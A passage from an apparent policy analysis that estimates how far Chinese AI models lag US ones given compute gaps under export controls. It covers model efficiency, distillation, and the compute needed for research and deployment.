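The table assumes that the size of each side's runs is proportional to its compute and that both use equally good methods.

| Compute gap | Lag if runs grow 5-fold a year | Lag if runs grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (leading developers, Parrack) | 9 months | 16 months |
| 7 (Rhodium, transactional policy, 2027) | 15 months | 25 months |
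| 12 (Rhodium, strict policy, 2027) | 19 months | 33 months |
| 17 (Rhodium, strict policy and weak production, 2030) | 21 months | 37 months |

Moving from Rhodium's transactional policy to its strict one would add only about four months to the lag in 2027, or seven months if frontier runs grew more slowly. A policy can therefore greatly change China's compute while only modestly changing its models' position. But the same compute gap causes a longer lag when frontier runs grow more slowly, so the controls could affect models more around 2030 than they do now.

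Parrack's estimate of a 3.5-fold compute gap between leading US and Chinese developers would by itself explain a nine-month lag. If the true gap is closer to 10-fold, compute alone would put Chinese models about 17 months behind, and Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways.

More efficient designs are one of those ways. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Cunningham estimates that pre-training it took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did. That is about a twentieth of Grok 4's compute. By the formula, a model trained with that much compute would trail Grok 4 by nearly two years, yet some Western commentators described K3 as frontier-class. The estimate leaves out later training and experiments, so it understates the total compute used to develop the model.

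Efficiency gains lower the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Controls that keep China from matching the largest training run may therefore not stop it from building a model good enough for most purposes. These gains do not necessarily favour China, since American developers can also adopt published methods and apply them to more chips.

Chinese developers may also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Distillation lets a developer catch up with less compute because another developer has already made the discoveries. It is much less useful for taking the lead, and it depends on continued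 access to American models.

A change in the lag is poor evidence about the effect of chip controls. Ahmed links the possible nine-month lag to export controls, still-maturing Chinese hardware and a crackdown on distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, any of the three could be responsible.

### Experiments and deployment

The usual reply to these doubts is that training one good model is only a small part of what developers use compute for. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A determined developer can gather enough chips for one run, but it also needs compute to find the next improvement and serve millions of users.

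More compute lets a developer test more ideas at once, though the benefit grows more slowly than the number of chips. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability, which is roughly the square root of the advantage. If that relationship holds, a tenfold advantage would make research about three times as fast, which is still a large difference if it continues for several years.

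Deployment capacity is closer to proportional to compute. If American and Chinese models were equally good, a nine-to-one compute advantage would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and one American developer matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units against 0.5). The ratio falls to 13 if five American developers each match China's research. Matching it would also take more than the small fraction of each developer's compute that Parrack suggests. Half of China's compute would be about 4.5% of the world total, or between 30% and 45% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

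If most of DeepSeek's customers wanted the larger version of its V4 model, serving them could take up all of the company's Huawei chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that it had an allocation of about 16,000. Cunningham estimates that these could process 3.1 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the larger version, compared with 11 trillion to 17 trillion with the smaller one. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services is between 3 trillion and 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding its free chatbot.

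Huawei's chips are better suited to serving users than to training. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 generates about three times as much text as an Ascend 950DT, whereas its advantage in training is eight- to tenfold. For serving users, an H100e of 950DTs is therefore worth about 60% more than its rating. As Ascends replace imported chips, China's deployment will suffer less than its national total in H100e implies, and its frontier training will suffer more.
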